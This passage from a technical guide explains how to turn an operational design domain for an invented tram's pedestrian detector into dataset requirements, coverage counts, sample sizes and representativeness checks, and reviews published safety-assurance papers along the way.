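so supp(s) contains all the images, or other data points, that show scenario s. If the set is empty, the dataset has no example of that scenario. Rabe proposes using the function to assess whether every scenario has data, whether it has enough, and whether the proportions are right. This link is the main addition to OpenODD, which in Rabe's view does not address dataset management or coverage. It works in both directions, since an engineer can start from a scenario and find its images or start from an image and find the scenario that justifies keeping it.

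The workflow has five steps:

1. Describe the domain in ordinary language.
2. Break the description down into dimensions, such as road type and weather.
3. Write the formal domain as a set of scenarios.
4. Analyse an existing dataset along the same dimensions.
5. Adapt the dataset by removing data that the domain does not need and collecting what is missing.

The removals in step 5 need caution. A strict filter might discard the tram team's counterexamples, such as posters and mannequins. It would also discard examples from just beyond the domain's limits, which EASA recognises can improve a model.

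Rabe's abstract describes a substantial reduction in data "while preserving performance", but the experiments to test this had not yet been run. The plan was to apply the process to three public driving datasets, KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes, and measure the size and coverage of the reduced datasets and the performance of the resulting models. The formalisation organises the work clearly, but its effect on a detector is unknown until those experiments are done.

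### The tram domain in five parameters

The invented tram's detector examines one image at a time, so the team leaves motion to the hazard analysis and chooses five parameters that describe what a single image can show. Each numerical band includes its lower limit.

| Parameter | How the team measures it | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Lux at track level | Dark (under 50), dim (50–2,000), daylight (2,000 or more) |
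| Precipitation or fog | Rain gauge and visibility sensor at the nearest stop | None, rain, snow, fog |
| Distance | Metres from the camera to the person | Under 10, 10–30, 30–75 |
| Posture | Labeller's choice from four example pictures | Upright, crouching, sitting, lying |
| Occlusion | Share of the labelled box that other objects hide | Under 25%, 25–60%, 60–90% |

The distance bands come from the stopping formula. With the same delay and braking as before, a tram needs about 27 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 71 metres from 50 km/h, the highest speed on the line. The band under 10 metres covers people who step out from behind a standing tram.

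"Sitting" includes people in wheelchairs and on bicycles. Occlusion follows the team's labelling rule, which puts a person and anything they carry in one box. Someone hidden behind a mattress they are carrying therefore counts as fully visible, while someone hidden behind a parked van does not. If the table said only "share of the person hidden", readers could easily confuse the two cases.

The number of combinations is

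3 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 432

The team then adds one rule. The operator suspends service when visibility falls below 100 metres and limits trams to 30 km/h in lighter fog. A tram at that speed can stop within 30 metres, so in fog the detector does not need to find people further away than that:

fog ⇒ distance < 30 m

The rule removes every combination that includes both fog and the longest distance band. There are 3 × 1 × 1 × 4 × 3 = 36 of these, which leaves 396.

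These 36 combinations are out of scope, but they can still occur. People will stand 50 metres ahead of the tram in fog, and some will appear in the images, so the team decides to count a detection in such an image as neither a success nor a false alarm. The exclusion depends on drivers keeping to 30 km/h, so the team records the operator's speed instruction as its source in the document. If the operator withdraws the instruction, the 36 combinations come back into scope.

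Combining precipitation and fog in one parameter keeps the table short, but it leaves no entry for an image with both rain and fog. The team assigns such an image to whichever reduces visibility more. BSI advises developers to consider combinations of weather attributes, so a real project might well use two parameters, even though this increases the number of combinations.

Finally, the team adds the expected frequencies, counted in encounters with people near the track. It records joint frequencies for parameters that share a cause in its causal graph, such as the season, because multiplying their separate frequencies can give the wrong result. Suppose 40% of encounters take place in the dark and 30% in rain. If darkness and rain were independent, 0.40 × 0.30 = 12% of encounters would involve both. The earlier estimate for night rain was 20%, because both are more common in winter on this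 invented line. Where the team has no evidence about how two parameters are related, it writes "unknown" instead of multiplying their frequencies.

### Common faults in a written domain

The five-parameter table lacks two parameters it needs, clothing and body height. The causal graph showed that a detector trained on track workers may learn to look for reflective vests, and a dataset could fill all 396 combinations using only people in vests. Bennaceur and colleagues found that their detector missed children. These omissions would lead to what Kaakai and colleagues call novelty, where images seem to be inside the domain but differ from the training data in a way that matters.

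Adding two values for clothing and two for height would raise the number of combinations from 396 to 1,584. The team instead keeps the five parameters and adds a separate list of attributes that must vary within each combination, starting with clothing and height. It also requires the data to include people in dark clothes on the track at night. This compromise does not guarantee that a child in dark clothes will appear in rain, so the team would have to make an attribute a full parameter if tests showed that it affected detection.

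A range copied from the available data is harder to notice because it looks precise. If the foggiest pilot image shows visibility of 400 metres, an engineer may write "fog: 400 metres or more", and the dataset will then match the domain simply because the limit came from the data. The simplest safeguard is to record a source for every limit. "Operator's rule book" and "stopping distance at 50 km/h" are acceptable sources, but "lowest value in the pilot data" belongs only in the narrower domain of a model, like the sea-level limit in the flight envelope.

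Some parameters seem reasonable but are hard to measure. "Small depths" of snow, for example, doesn't specify a depth. A rainfall limit has a number, but BSI warns that rain at the vehicle can be significantly heavier than the reported average. The tram team's gauge may therefore show light rain while heavy rain falls at the next stop, so the team needs to record how far the gauge was from where each image was taken.

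Software that recognises conditions in the images themselves could help. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* tested this with ten images for each of its 232 concepts, and most of the images were taken in daylight. Each image in that classification test had only one correct label, so the researchers could measure how often a model found the labelled condition but not how often it reported conditions that were absent. The rate of false reports matters just as much to a tram team that wants to tag night images automatically.

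Other limits are based on human vision and don't suit a camera. BSI grades snowfall by how far a person can see, and notes that visibility applies directly only to sensors that work at visible wavelengths. Its threshold for night is 1 lux. Street lamps usually provide more light than that, so most night images from a city tram would fall into BSI's middle band, together with images taken at dusk. The tram team therefore raised its own night threshold to 50 lux. A lux threshold is also not enough to describe daylight, because low sun on wet rails easily exceeds 2,000 lux and can still dazzle the camera. BSI's taxonomy includes the sun's height and direction, and the team added both to its list of attributes that must vary.

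Even a distance in metres can mislead. The height of a person in the image is approximately

h = f · H / d

where H is the person's real height, d is the distance, and f is the focal length of the camera measured in pixels. With an invented f of 1,200, an adult 1.8 metres tall at 75 metres is about 29 pixels high. A person lying on the track, about 0.3 metres high, is only 5 pixels high. The document treats both as "30–75 metres", and a driver might recognise either, but the detector may have almost nothing to work with in the second case. The team should keep the combination in the domain and look for another remedy, such as a longer lens or a lower speed limit. If it deleted the combination because the camera performs badly there, the tram would still travel at 50 km/h towards a person it could not detect in time.

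## Turning the domain into dataset requirements

A recording crew could not work from the tram's parameter table alone. The table includes snow, for example, but the crew also needs dataset requirements that specify how many people to record in snow, at what distances, and on what grounds the team might reject the recordings.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, ask teams to derive data requirements from the safety requirements on the learned component and to justify them in a report. They mostly do not explain how to write these requirements. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, acknowledge that AMLAS clarifies what a team has to demonstrate but gives no detailed methods for doing it.

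### Rewriting "images in varying weather"

One of the developers interviewed by Heyn and colleagues had been puzzled by a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions". The invented tram team could turn that phrase into something usable in five steps:

1. **Pair a safety requirement with a domain parameter.** The hazard "person reported too late" leads to an invented requirement that the detector miss at most 1% of people 10–30 metres ahead. The parameter is "precipitation or fog", which has four values.
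2. **Ask what the model needs in order to learn.** It needs training images of people in all four conditions. Clothing and height must vary within each, or the model may associate snow with adults in winter coats.
3. **Ask what a test needs in order to reveal a failure.** It needs enough independent encounters in each condition for a miss rate above 1% to show up.
4. **Write down a number and the reason for it.**
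5. **Write the check, and list the information it uses.** If the check counts encounters in snow, the crew has to store a weather reading with every recording.

The result for the test data might be:

For each weather value (none, rain, snow and fog), the test set shall contain at least 299 separate encounters with a person 10–30 metres from the camera, and no two encounters shall share both a person and a day. If the detector misses nobody in 299 independent encounters, the team can claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of people in that condition. A script counts encounters by weather reading and labelled distance, and rejects the test set if any count is below 299.

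The team estimates the amount of training data separately, from the learning curve. In the earlier example, it estimated that a miss rate of 1% would take about 64,000 training images of night rain, and it will revise that figure each time it trains a model. The 299 changes only if the team changes the safety target or the confidence it wants.

Published requirements often lack one of the three parts. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is probably the closest published parallel to the tram. It describes a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. It adapts data requirements from earlier work, removing the word "sufficient" to make them more specific. One requires images at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, and each group of requirements has a written rationale. But the distance requirement has no minimum count, so it is unclear how many images would satisfy it.

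*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* has the opposite problem. One of its sample requirements is a test set of at least 2,200 frames, which is easy to check, but the paper shows no calculation behind the number. At ten frames per second, a single video of less than four minutes would meet it. Another sample requirement limits pedestrian images to those in which other objects hide no more than 70% of the person. A dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would pass, but the limit would exclude some of the images of heavily hidden people that the tram team most needs.

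The third step, asking what a test needs, is easy to skip. The braking project's traceability matrix links 12 safety requirements for the learned component to its data requirements and marks two as unrelated to data. That is reasonable for the first, which is about processing speed. The second limits how often the detector may miss a pedestrian within five consecutive images. Testing it requires image sequences, even if the detector examines one image at a time and can be trained without them.

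### General rules and project requirements

Some rules apply to any dataset, and a team should not have to rediscover them for each project. The French DEEL group, which also wrote the white paper by Delseny and colleagues, therefore puts general rules and project requirements in separate documents. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) lists 44 numbered general recommendations. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) describes the second document, a Dataset Requirement Specification for the particular project. The specification combines requirements that come from the system with requirements that apply the general rules to that project.

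| General rule | Purpose | Entry in the invented tram specification |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test datasets "must be traceable to this ODD" | Anyone can ask why an image is in the dataset | Every image of a person carries the number of one combination in the domain |
| "Dataset specifications must be done rigorously before data acquisitions" | The team cannot adjust the requirements to fit the data it happens to have | The team approves version 1 before the first day of recording |
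| "The train set and test set must not overlap" | The test measures performance on new cases | No recording session contributes to both sets |
| "The same object of interest shall be labelled identically" | The model does not learn from contradictory answers | Suppliers follow the rule of one box around a person and anything they carry |

The general document cannot contain the project's numbers. Its appendix on railway conditions grades fog, rain and snow only as "strong", "low" or "no", so each project has to decide what counts as strong fog for its own camera.

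Picard and colleagues want three experts to write the project document: one in the application, such as a train driver's task, one in cameras and other recording equipment, and one in machine learning. To find out which conditions matter, they follow the path of light from its source to the sensor and ask what could change the image along the way. For a system that reads railway signals, these conditions include the banking of the track and the vibration of the camera. The method also suits the tram, where it would probably have revealed the glare from wet rails without any pilot images.

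They also require "innocuity", which means the dataset must specify nothing beyond the intended function unless the team shows that the addition is harmless. A night dataset in which everyone wears a reflective vest would break this rule, because a model that detects vests instead of people would also fit the data.

A third document, the Dataset Verification Plan, contains a procedure for checking each requirement. The team has to write it before creating the dataset, because some checks need information that nobody can recover later. Picard and colleagues give the example of the height of the sun, which affects shadows and flare. Their check calculates the sun's height from the time and place of each image and allows a 10% error in each band. If the crew did not store GPS positions and times, the check would be impossible.

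The scheme is sensible and takes fairly little work to adopt. But Picard and colleagues illustrate it only on the railway case and do not report whether a dataset built this way produced a better model.

Traceability also depends on how finely the team divides the domain. If every image taken in a town traces to the single entry "urban", the link does not justify any particular image. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes placing a "domain coverage model" between the high-level requirements and the dataset, and splitting any part of the model that too many images trace to. The right level of detail may not be clear until some data exists, so a team should expect to divide a few parameters further after its first recordings. Software can maintain the links. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) presents a tool that connects data to requirements and generates a traceability matrix,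 and uses the matrix to review a sample of the dataset.

### Sorting requirements by property

A list of properties helps a team notice types of requirements it has forgotten. AMLAS uses four properties, and *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* reports nine from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles. The last column of the table gives invented examples based on the everyday meaning of each property's name.

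| Property | AMLAS | ISO/PAS 8800 | Example for the tram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Yes | No | The camera is at the height it will have on the tram |
| Completeness | Yes | Yes | Every combination in the domain has examples |
| Accuracy | Yes | Yes | Each box edge is within 5 pixels of the person's outline |
| Balance | Yes | No | Each posture has at least a set number of examples |
| Representativeness | No | Yes | Night rain makes up 20% of encounters in the test set |
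| Correctness | No | Yes | No label contradicts the labelling rules |
| Independence | No | Yes | Training and test images come from different days and stops |
| Integrity | No | Yes | Nobody can alter an image without leaving a record |
| Temporality | No | Yes | Night images show the street lamps now in use |
| Traceability | No | Yes | Each image leads back to a requirement and a hazard |
| Verifiability | No | Yes | Each requirement has a check that someone can carry out |

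The lists share only completeness and accuracy, but they differ less than this suggests, because Hawkins and colleagues also deal with independence by hiding the verification data from the developers, and ask for a log that explains how each dataset meets its requirements. A team that works only from the four AMLAS headings is more likely to miss integrity and temporality.

The longer list omits relevance, which matters for a tram. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, point out that trucks and trams can carry cameras higher than cars do, so models trained on car datasets may transfer less well to them. A dataset recorded from cars could be complete, accurate and representative of the weather but still show every pedestrian from a lower viewpoint than the tram's cameras would.

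Balance and representativeness can conflict. A dataset with equal numbers of people standing and lying down would be balanced but nothing like real service. AMLAS defines balance broadly enough to include any required distribution, so the team has to specify which one it means. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model for predicting acute kidney failure whose training data came 93.6% from men. A requirement on the share of women would have exposed the problem before training.

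Accuracy requirements should also include a number. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. Hawkins and colleagues report that a model for reading retinal images made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements over the labels by discussion rather than by majority vote.

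### From a system failure target to a model target

The 1% miss rate for the tram was an assumption. In a real project, it has to be derived from how often the whole system is allowed to fail.

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, worked through this for a car that keeps itself in the middle of a motorway lane, and presented the result at the ISSRE conference on software reliability. A learned model finds the lane markings in camera images. The requirements run through several levels, of which these are the main ones:

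- **System:** the car leaves the safe area with a probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour.
- **Perception:** the estimate of the car's sideways position is wrong by more than 0.66 metres for over 143 consecutive frames with a probability of at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.
- **Model:** accuracy is at least 0.889, recall is above 0.910 and precision is above 0.995.

They write the requirements between perception and model using a sentence template with slots for the context, the measure, the threshold, the number of inputs, the probability of failure and the confidence. An ordinary requirement such as "when lane markings are visible, the detector shall output their positions" omits most of these.

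Two steps in the chain are weak. The calculation for errors that persist over time gives a maximum error rate of 0.027, or an accuracy of at least 0.973. Shahbeigi and colleagues require an accuracy of only 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. They cite other safeguards in the system and validation results, but leave the full derivation to a longer paper. They also limit the mean squared position error to "0.66 m", although a squared error is in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, which exceeds the limit it should enforce. A reviewer can find these problems only because the steps are written down, so traceability is useful even when the numbers are wrong.

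Shahbeigi and colleagues attach each model requirement to a list of "partial operational domains". They start with one, such as sunny weather, and add others that differ by at least one attribute until the list covers everything relevant to the model. Attributes they consider irrelevant stay in the description with a tag, so that a reviewer can disagree. They leave dataset requirements to future work, but each partial domain would be a natural unit for counting examples.

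*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* continues as far as a sample size. Its example is an aircraft that warns its pilots about no-entry signs while taxiing. The system may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. It examines 12 images and confirms the sign if at least six of them contain a detection, so it fails when the model misses the sign in seven or more. If the model misses each image independently with probability p, then

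P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The failure probability reaches the target at p ≈ 0.124, and the paper sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

Like the tram's overall miss rate, p depends on how often each kind of input occurs in service, so the samples used to estimate it must come from the described domain. By the paper's calculation, a team needs 26,393 independent samples to estimate p to within 0.012 with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error.

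The paper acknowledges that neighbouring video images are not independent, but argues that the binomial formula is still acceptable for setting the requirement, though not for verifying it. I think that understates the problem. Suppose the model misses 10% of signs in every one of their 12 images and detects every other sign in every image. It meets the limit of 0.1 per image, but the system fails on 10% of signs, 500 times the target. Testing the paper's separate requirement for the complete sequence would expose the failure. With no failures allowed, a test at 95% confidence would take about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign.

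### How many examples the tram needs

If the detector's true miss rate were 1%, the probability of no misses in n independent encounters would be 0.99ⁿ. The team wants this to be at most 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

Each combination needs 299 encounters, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. All 432 combinations in the parameter table need 432 × 299 = 129,168 encounters. The fog rule reduces the combinations to 396 and the total to 118,404.

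Even this total does not support a claim about all the combinations at once. A combination with a true miss rate of exactly 1% has almost a 5% chance of passing, so if all 396 were that bad, about 20 would pass by luck. To be 95% confident about every combination together, the team could divide the 5% by 396, which would require 894 encounters per combination, or 354,024 in total.

The test is also harsh on a good detector. One with a miss rate of 0.5% would get through 299 encounters without a miss only 22% of the time. The standard by Cappi and colleagues includes a formula that allows for misses:

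p ≤ p̂ + √((2p̂ / n) · ln(1/δ)) + (2/n) · ln(1/δ)

p̂ is the miss rate in the test, n is the number of independent examples, and the bound on the true rate p holds with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, 16 misses in 3,200 encounters give a bound of just under 1%. With no misses, a 1% bound takes 600 encounters under this formula rather than 299, because the formula is a general approximation and the first calculation is exact.

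At the other extreme, the team could require only that every allowed pair of values appear together in at least one recording. The two longest lists, weather and posture, have four values each, so this takes at least 4 × 4 = 16 recordings, and a well-chosen set of 16 is enough even with the fog rule. Those recordings would show that the crew can record people lying down in snow, but a single encounter gives almost no information about the miss rate. They could also leave out a dangerous combination of three values, such as a person lying down in snow in the dark. Covering every set of three would take at least 48 recordings.

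Neither 16 nor 118,404 is obviously right. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues describe a case with 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, which make 16,856 combinations. A team that wanted 299 examples of each combination would need about 5 million examples. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will have gaps, and they ask the team to explain why each gap does not undermine safety.

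### More data where the risk is higher

One acceptable explanation is that some misses are less dangerous than others. Shahbeigi and colleagues compare missing a pedestrian on the pavement with missing one in the vehicle's path. The model makes the same error in both cases, but only the second is likely to kill someone.

The tram team could therefore assign each combination to a risk level, based on how often it occurs and whether the driver would probably see the person anyway. Each level has its own limit on the miss rate, and the same calculation gives the number of encounters. The division below is invented.

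| Risk | Highest acceptable miss rate | Encounters per combination | Combinations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 299 | 40 | 11,960 |
| Medium | 3% | 99 | 156 | 15,444 |
| Low | 10% | 29 | 200 | 5,800 |

The total is 33,204, a little over a quarter of the original figure. The collection is still large, but the team can now use the hazard analysis to justify each number.

This saving gives people in low-risk combinations a weaker guarantee, and whoever approves the hazard analysis has to accept that explicitly. A team will also be tempted to classify a combination as low-risk because it is hard to record, so a reviewer should check for this. Merging combinations also reduces the amount of data needed. If the team believes that the detector behaves the same way in dim light and in daylight, it can count them together, but it has to support that belief with test results.

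Some of the high-risk combinations will be impossible to schedule. Kroth and colleagues rated how well a crew can plan for each part of an urban domain. Roads and the recording vehicle scored highest, weather scored in the middle, and the behaviour of other road users and temporary changes such as roadworks scored low. The tram crew can plan to record a particular stop when rain is forecast, but not a stranger falling onto the track.

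Kroth and colleagues plan to collect data for both trucks and trams by driving along streets with embedded rails. This leaves out many pedestrian zones, which are often closed to trucks although trams run through them every day. A team that bought such a dataset for trams would need its own recordings of these zones, where trams meet the most people.

To show people lying or crouching on the track, the team will have to use actors, dummies or simulated images. The requirement should specify which of these are acceptable and in what proportion. Hawkins and colleagues allow simulated data but expect the team to show that its differences from reality do not matter for safety.

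### Why video frames do not count as examples

A person who takes five seconds to cross the track appears in 50 frames of a video at ten frames per second. The frames show the same coat, the same light and nearly the same background. If the detector misses the person in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this situation. If each encounter provides m frames, and the correlation between the results for two frames of the same encounter is ρ, then

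effective sample size = number of frames / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

With m = 50 and an assumed ρ of 0.9, the divisor is 45.1, so matching 299 independent examples would take about 13,500 frames from 270 encounters. Recording 50 frames of each person instead of one reduces the number of encounters only from 299 to 270. The tram requirement therefore specifies a number of encounters and limits how often the same person may appear. Staged recordings need particular care because 299 scenes with the same four actors are much less informative than 299 scenes with different people.

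Similar frames cause a separate problem when some go into the training set and others into the test set. The model is then tested on images that are almost the same as those it was trained on, so its score is too high. Cappi and colleagues warn against splitting consecutive frames between the sets. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* also considers independence violated if all the data comes from the same streets in the same weather. The tram team should therefore assign whole days and stops to one set or the other before extracting frames.

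### Separate requirements for training and test data

If one encounter in 10,000 involves a person lying on the track, a dataset of 10,000 encounters that matched real service would contain about one such case, which is too few for training or testing. If the team adds hundreds more, the dataset will overstate how often the tram meets people lying on the track.

The DEEL documents differ on whether a dataset must match the class proportions found in operation. A draft rule quoted by Picard and colleagues requires this for every class, with a justification for any difference. Cappi and colleagues apply strict proportions only to tests of operational performance and let training data over-represent difficult or critical situations. The second version is better because training and test sets serve different purposes. Hawkins and colleagues describe another kind of test, with a verification set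 that should concentrate on realistic ways to make the model fail, because difficult conditions rarely coincide in data that reflects normal operation.

The tram team can resolve the conflict by writing separate requirements for three datasets:

| Dataset | Mix of conditions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Extra examples of rare and dangerous cases | Give the model enough to learn from |
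| Operational test set | The same proportions as in service | Estimate how often the detector will miss people |
| Stress test set | Numbers set by risk level | Find the combinations in which it fails |

Mixing the two test sets would produce a meaningless average. In the earlier example, the detector missed 10% of people in night rain and 1% elsewhere. In a stress test with 1,000 encounters of each kind, it would miss 100 + 10 = 110 people out of 2,000, or 5.5%. Weighting the two miss rates by how often each condition occurs gives the correct rate for service, 2.8% as before. If the team knows the frequencies well, it can estimate service performance from the stress test. It still needs the operational set for combinations whose frequency is marked "unknown".

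Adding extra dangerous scenes to the training data may cause false alarms, because people are on the track far more often in those data than a tram driver encounters them. Each unnecessary emergency brake can throw standing passengers to the floor, so the team should choose the detector's alarm threshold using validation data in which such scenes are as common as they are in service.

The team also needs a requirement for false alarms, which can be expressed in hours of ordinary running rather than in encounters. To claim with 95% confidence that the tram brakes needlessly at most once in 1,000 hours, the team needs about 3,000 hours without a false alarm. Twenty trams with cameras running ten hours a day would record that in 15 days, and someone would need to review only the video where the detector had reported a person.

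## Checking a dataset against its domain and revising both

When the recording crew delivers its first images, the tram team can compare them with the domain it wrote down. Every encounter with a person needs a tag for each of the five parameters: light, weather, distance, posture and occlusion. A script then counts the encounters in each of the 396 combinations, compares the counts with the requirements, and lists the gaps. Tagging is easy if the crew stored weather readings, times and positions with each recording, but takes more work if someone else recorded the data.

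### Tagging other people's recordings

Kroth and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for gaps in public datasets for city trucks and trams. They compare a "defined" domain, built from situations such as a truck turning in a narrow street, with a "recorded" domain, which is whatever the sensors captured. Published driving datasets seldom describe the roads in much detail, so the researchers looked up each recording's GPS positions in OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map, to get road types, widths and height limits. For past weather they suggest Open-Meteo, which relies on weather models and may not match the rain in a particular street. Information about roadworks mostly can't be recovered, because datasets rarely label them and no comparable database lists them.

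The researchers applied the method to nuScenes, recorded from a car in Boston and Singapore, and TruckScenes, recorded from a truck in Bavaria. They then ran similar map queries for all truck-accessible roads within 10 km of the centre of Darmstadt, where they plan to record. The area has 33 roundabouts, compared with four in nuScenes and ten in TruckScenes. It also has 49 tram crossings and some junctions where both roads are about 2.5 metres wide, slightly narrower than the widest vehicle European law allows.

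The roundabout figures are a good reason to record in Darmstadt, but they do not show that 33 would be enough. They also do not include how often the vehicle passed each roundabout or whether anyone was crossing at the time. Trams are a weaker reason to record there, because Kroth and colleagues give no count of tram crossings in the two existing datasets. Their search for narrow junctions could find only roads whose width a volunteer had entered. They plan to repeat the comparison after each round of recording until the remaining gaps are acceptable. So far, they have released a sample of truck data.

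### Counting combinations

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) give a more complete counting procedure in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They group related parameters, work out which depend on one another, remove impossible or harmless combinations, divide what remains into bins, and list every combination of bins that contains no data.

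The researchers' example is VerticalCAS, an experimental neural network that tells a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five inputs have 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins, which makes 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers used a single bin for the other aircraft's vertical speed, which never changed in their simulations, and a single bin for the network's previous advice, which left 192,000 combinations. Their 1.97 million rows of simulation data covered 6,455 of these combinations, or 3.36%.

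Next they removed encounters that could no longer become dangerous. An aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, about 53.3 feet per second, and a near collision means a height difference of 100 feet or less. With τ seconds left until the aircraft are closest, the largest height difference that still matters is

h_max = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 · τ)

With ten seconds left, this is about 633 feet. A second rule removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. The two rules left 76,416 combinations, of which the data covered 2,001, or 2.62%. Coverage fell because the rules removed more than two thirds of the combinations in the data.

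Stefani and colleagues state that the reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination. This is convincing for the height limit, which follows from how fast an aircraft can move, but doubtful for the second rule. If an aircraft is descending away from another one above it and the network wrongly advises a climb, the aircraft could climb back into danger. The rule removes this case from the coverage check.

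A combination counts as covered in this study if it contains a single row. As the researchers point out, this shows only that someone exercised the system there, and says nothing about whether the system responded correctly. The tram team counts a combination as covered only when it has the number of encounters its risk level requires. Suppose the first stress test set has at least one encounter in 231 of the 396 combinations but enough encounters in only 64. Coverage is then 58% by the first definition and 16% by the second. Part of the gap list might look like this:

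| Combination | Needed | Found | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, rain, 10–30 m, upright, under 25% hidden | 299 | 412 | None |
| Dark, rain, 10–30 m, lying, under 25% hidden | 299 | 6 | Stage scenes with actors and dummies |
| Daylight, snow, 30–75 m, sitting, 25–60% hidden | 99 | 0 | Record next winter |
| Dark, fog, 30–75 m, upright, under 25% hidden | Out of scope | 14 | Check how fast the trams were going |

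### When the list of labels is too short

A high coverage figure can also come from an incomplete list of conditions. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) counted how many pairs of labels, such as "human" with "tram track", appeared together in at least one image of RailSem19, a set of 8,500 images taken from trains and trams. They found 712 of 714 pairs, or 99.71%. But the test images showed only sunny, rainy or cloudy weather, with no fog. When the researchers added artificial fog to all the test images, the average overlap between the areas the model marked and the correct areas fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

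This was one trial of a four-step process for improving test data:

1. Choose a measure of data quality, such as coverage of label pairs, and identify the kind of defect it can reveal.
2. Apply the measure, and collect new data if the result is below the target.
3. Test the model on the new data. If it performs worse than before, the new data has exposed a weakness.
4. Repeat with a different measure to look for other kinds of defect.

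The second trial used a model that recognises stop signs. It missed 3.33% of them in the original test images and 32.6% after the researchers added artificial snow. Sahu and Carlan write that the rate "dropped", but their figures show a rise. In images with small, deliberately calculated changes, the model detected a stop sign that was not there in 25.82% of cases.

The process clearly finds weaknesses, although the snow and fog were artificial and real weather might affect the models more or less. The third step needs care because Sahu and Carlan use the drop in performance to decide what to add, so a team could discard new images that the model handles well. Those images are the evidence that the model works in snow, and the tram team would need them to fill its combinations.

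### Comparing proportions

To judge whether the dataset is representative, the team needs expected frequencies from outside the dataset. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends real-world data if it exists, then a reference simulation, then an assumption based on physics, then expert knowledge or a standard. If none of these is available, the developers mark the parameter as undefined. They record the source in every case.

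The researchers then compare the expected share P(c) of each condition with its share Q(c) in the data, using two measures:

D = Σ P(c) · ln(P(c) / Q(c))

V = √( Σ (Q(c) − P(c))² / P(c) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and V is a version of Cramér's V. Both are zero when the proportions match. In the tram's earlier mismatch, night rain makes up 20% of encounters but 2% of the images, so D is 0.20 · ln(10) + 0.80 · ln(0.80/0.98) ≈ 0.298, and V is 0.45. On the scale that Stefani and colleagues propose, D is "moderate" but V is a "fail", which is a good reason to follow their advice and require both to pass. The scale is only a guide, since EASA sets no limits.

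EASA's concept paper mentions a more familiar method, the chi-squared test, which checks whether a difference is too large to be chance. The test is of little use for very large datasets because it flags mismatches that hardly matter. If night rain made up 20.5% of the data instead of 20%, the test statistic would be about 1.6 with 10,000 independent examples, well below the usual limit of 3.84, but about 308 with 1.97 million. Stefani and colleagues found that the test rejected even their best-matched parameter, the time until the aircraft are closest, for which D was 0.0002.

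Their results for height difference show that data can cover a domain well without being representative of it. The data filled 89.65% of the bins, but D was 1.04, far above the failure limit of 0.5. Most encounters lay within 500 feet, while the expected distribution spread them over 2,800 feet in each direction. Stefani and colleagues concede that the distribution they had assumed was probably too broad, because real encounters tend to involve small height differences. The mismatch may therefore be partly due to a fault in the description of the domain.

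Empty bins also inflated the result. D would be infinite if a condition had an expected share but no data, so the researchers assigned each empty bin a share of one in a million. An empty bin that should hold 1% of the data then adds about 0.09 to D. The other bins hold slightly more than their expected share, which lowers D a little, but seven such empty bins are still enough for a "fail". If the assigned share were one in a billion, each would add 0.16. The researchers therefore require every bin to contain data before they rely on either measure.

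Their method checks one parameter at a time, so it can miss a serious gap in the tram's dataset. If 40% of encounters happen in the dark and 30% in rain, a dataset with these shares passes both checks even if no image shows rain in the dark. The team therefore also has to check the dataset against the joint frequencies it recorded for linked parameters.

Stefani and colleagues check proportions first and combinations second, because data added to correct the proportions changes which combinations are present. Adding hundreds of examples of people lying in snow to fill in missing combinations also distorts the proportions, so a team working on a single dataset could alternate between the two corrections indefinitely. The tram team avoids the problem by checking proportions in its operational test set and combinations in its stress test set.

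### Why averages mislead

Suppose each of 10,000 test images shows one person, and the detector misses 50 of them. Its miss rate is 0.5%, below the 1% target. If 100 of the images show rainy nights and account for 20 of the misses, the miss rate is 20% on rainy nights and 30/9,900, or 0.3%, on everything else. If rainy nights make up 20% of encounters, as before, the miss rate in service is about 4.2%, more than eight times the figure in the test report.

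The tags make this calculation possible, so the team should report a miss rate for every condition that has enough data. A rate based on 100 images is imprecise. With 20 misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 29%, assuming the images are independent, and even 13% is far too high. A team that examines hundreds of combinations will also find some with poor results by chance, so if a result is less extreme than this, the team should record new encounters in that combination and test again before drawing a conclusion.

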